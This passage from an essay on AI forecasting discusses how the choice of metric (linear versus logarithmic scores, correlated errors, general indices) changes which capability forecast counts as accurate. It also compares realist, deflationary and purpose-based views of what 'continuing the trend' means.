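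The new quantities look contrived, but using less contrived ones can also change which forecast is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster's predictions for a model's coding and maths scores are both 10 points too high, while another's are 5 points too high for coding and 5 too low for maths. The second forecaster was closer on each score, but the first got the gap between the scores exactly right, while the second missed it by 10 points. Someone who wants to know which skill will be stronger has good reason to prefer the first forecast.

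One reply to Miller is that some quantities are more natural than others. Fitelson considers this reply in a related debate about degrees of belief and doesn't see how to argue for it, because φ and ψ look just as contrived to someone who starts from α and β. He notes, however, that physical magnitudes such as velocity differ from truth values, which don't seem to have numerical properties. Benchmark scores are somewhere in between, because they are real counts of correct answers but nobody has shown that they are the natural units of ability.

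Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, takes a more promising approach by considering the errors that all observations and predictions contain. To illustrate, suppose errors in φ and ψ are independent and typically about 0.1. A standard statistical measure divides each miss by 0.1, squares it and adds the results, giving 7.3 for Theory 1 and 1 for Theory 2.

Errors in α and β are not independent, because both quantities are calculated from φ and ψ. They almost always go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.99. Theory 2 is too low on both, which is what a small error in φ would produce. Theory 1 is too low on α and exactly right on β, which is a very unusual combination. The measure that takes this into account is

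d² = eᵀC⁻¹e

where e is the list of misses and C contains the variances and covariances of the errors. For α and β, it again gives 7.3 and 1. If a matrix M converts the old quantities into the new ones, e becomes Me and C becomes MCMᵀ, so M cancels out. The reversal therefore disappears for every linear change of quantities that loses no information.

Taking a logarithm isn't a linear change, so whether the forecast of 60 or 150 minutes was better depends on how errors usually behave. The 60-minute forecast was better if errors tend to be a certain number of minutes, and the 150-minute forecast was better if they tend to be a certain factor. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. That is 7 hours down and 54 up, but 1.3 doublings down and 2.5 up, so the errors look closer to factors than to fixed amounts. This is a reason to score forecasts of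 time horizons in doublings, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what intelligence is.

### What "continues the trend" commits someone to

When someone says the next model will continue the trend, what they are claiming depends on what quantity they think the graphs show.

A realist thinks there is one underlying capability that all the tests measure imperfectly. The best evidence for this view is that very different tests largely agree. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and Epoch AI's index agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon. A realist can accept every row of the table above and blame the tests for any disagreement, as people could with early thermometers.

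But quantities can rise together without measuring the same thing. Children's height and vocabulary, for example, both increase with age. AI scores may rise together because companies keep spending more on compute and data, which improve performance on almost every test. The realist's case would be much stronger if scores on different tests were also correlated among models of the same age and training compute.

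In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) defends realism about particular abilities rather than about one general capability. Havlík argues that a network's abilities arise from the interactions of many neurons and that nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. If companies had built only very large models, nobody could have watched abilities appear with scale, but the models would still have had them. This is a good argument against the strong reading.

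An ability can be impossible to derive from single neurons and still improve gradually from one model to the next, so that impossibility is little evidence of a jump. Havlík points out that physicists found laws connecting the pressure, volume and temperature of gases before they could explain them in terms of molecules. Forecasters could likewise predict a large model's scores from those of smaller models without understanding the neurons in either.

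For the realist, a point on an index's trend line is evidence, but not proof, that capability has continued its trend, because equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in capability. A realist who claims that the trend in capability has continued therefore has to defend the assumption that the steps are equal as well as the forecast.

On the deflationary view, only the measures exist. If we already know a model's score on every test, the length of the jobs it can finish and what its users get done with it, learning that its "general capability" is 170 doesn't help us predict anything more. An index is a convenient summary, like average household size, which may be 2.4 people although no household has 2.4 people. This view removes some disputes about whether progress is "really" linear or exponential, because if one graph plots roughly the logarithm of what another plots, there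 is nothing further to settle.

People can recognize a bad measure, which is a difficulty for this view. A cooking test that counted only dishes per hour would be terrible, and we seem to know this because we have some idea of the skill it misses. A deflationist can answer that the test is bad because it fails to predict something else we could observe, such as whether anyone enjoys the food. That answer works whenever someone can name the other observation, as they can for most practical criticisms of benchmarks.

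A deflationist would regard "the next model will continue the trend" as an incomplete claim. A complete version might be that the best model released by June will score within 3 points of the line through the record-setting ECI scores since September 2024, which anyone could check. But many other complete versions are possible, some of which will turn out true and others false, and the deflationary view gives no reason to care about one more than another.

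The third position is that the metric should depend on the purpose. An employer who needs completed software should count completed software, however close the failures came. A teacher who uses a model to give hints may care more about partly correct answers. Once the purpose is set, the choice of metric is no longer arbitrary, and whether the trend continues is a question of fact.

This seems to me the most useful of the three for making decisions, but it needs two qualifications.

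A company trying to raise money may prefer the metric that gives the steepest graph for that purpose, so the choice of metric is more convincing when people make it before they see the results.

A forecast's purpose determines what to forecast, but not which metric to forecast it from. An employer may care about how many programs a model finishes, but if current models almost never finish the hardest ones, that count is a poor guide to next year's. Loss, or success on individual steps, may show improvement earlier. People who argue over partial credit often confuse the choice of what to forecast with the choice of which metric to forecast it from.

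On this view, someone who says the next model will continue the trend should be able to name the decision that depends on that forecast. A bank deciding how quickly to fix its software needs a forecast of how well the model will attack software. For Mythos Preview, a correct forecast of the general index would have left the bank unprepared.
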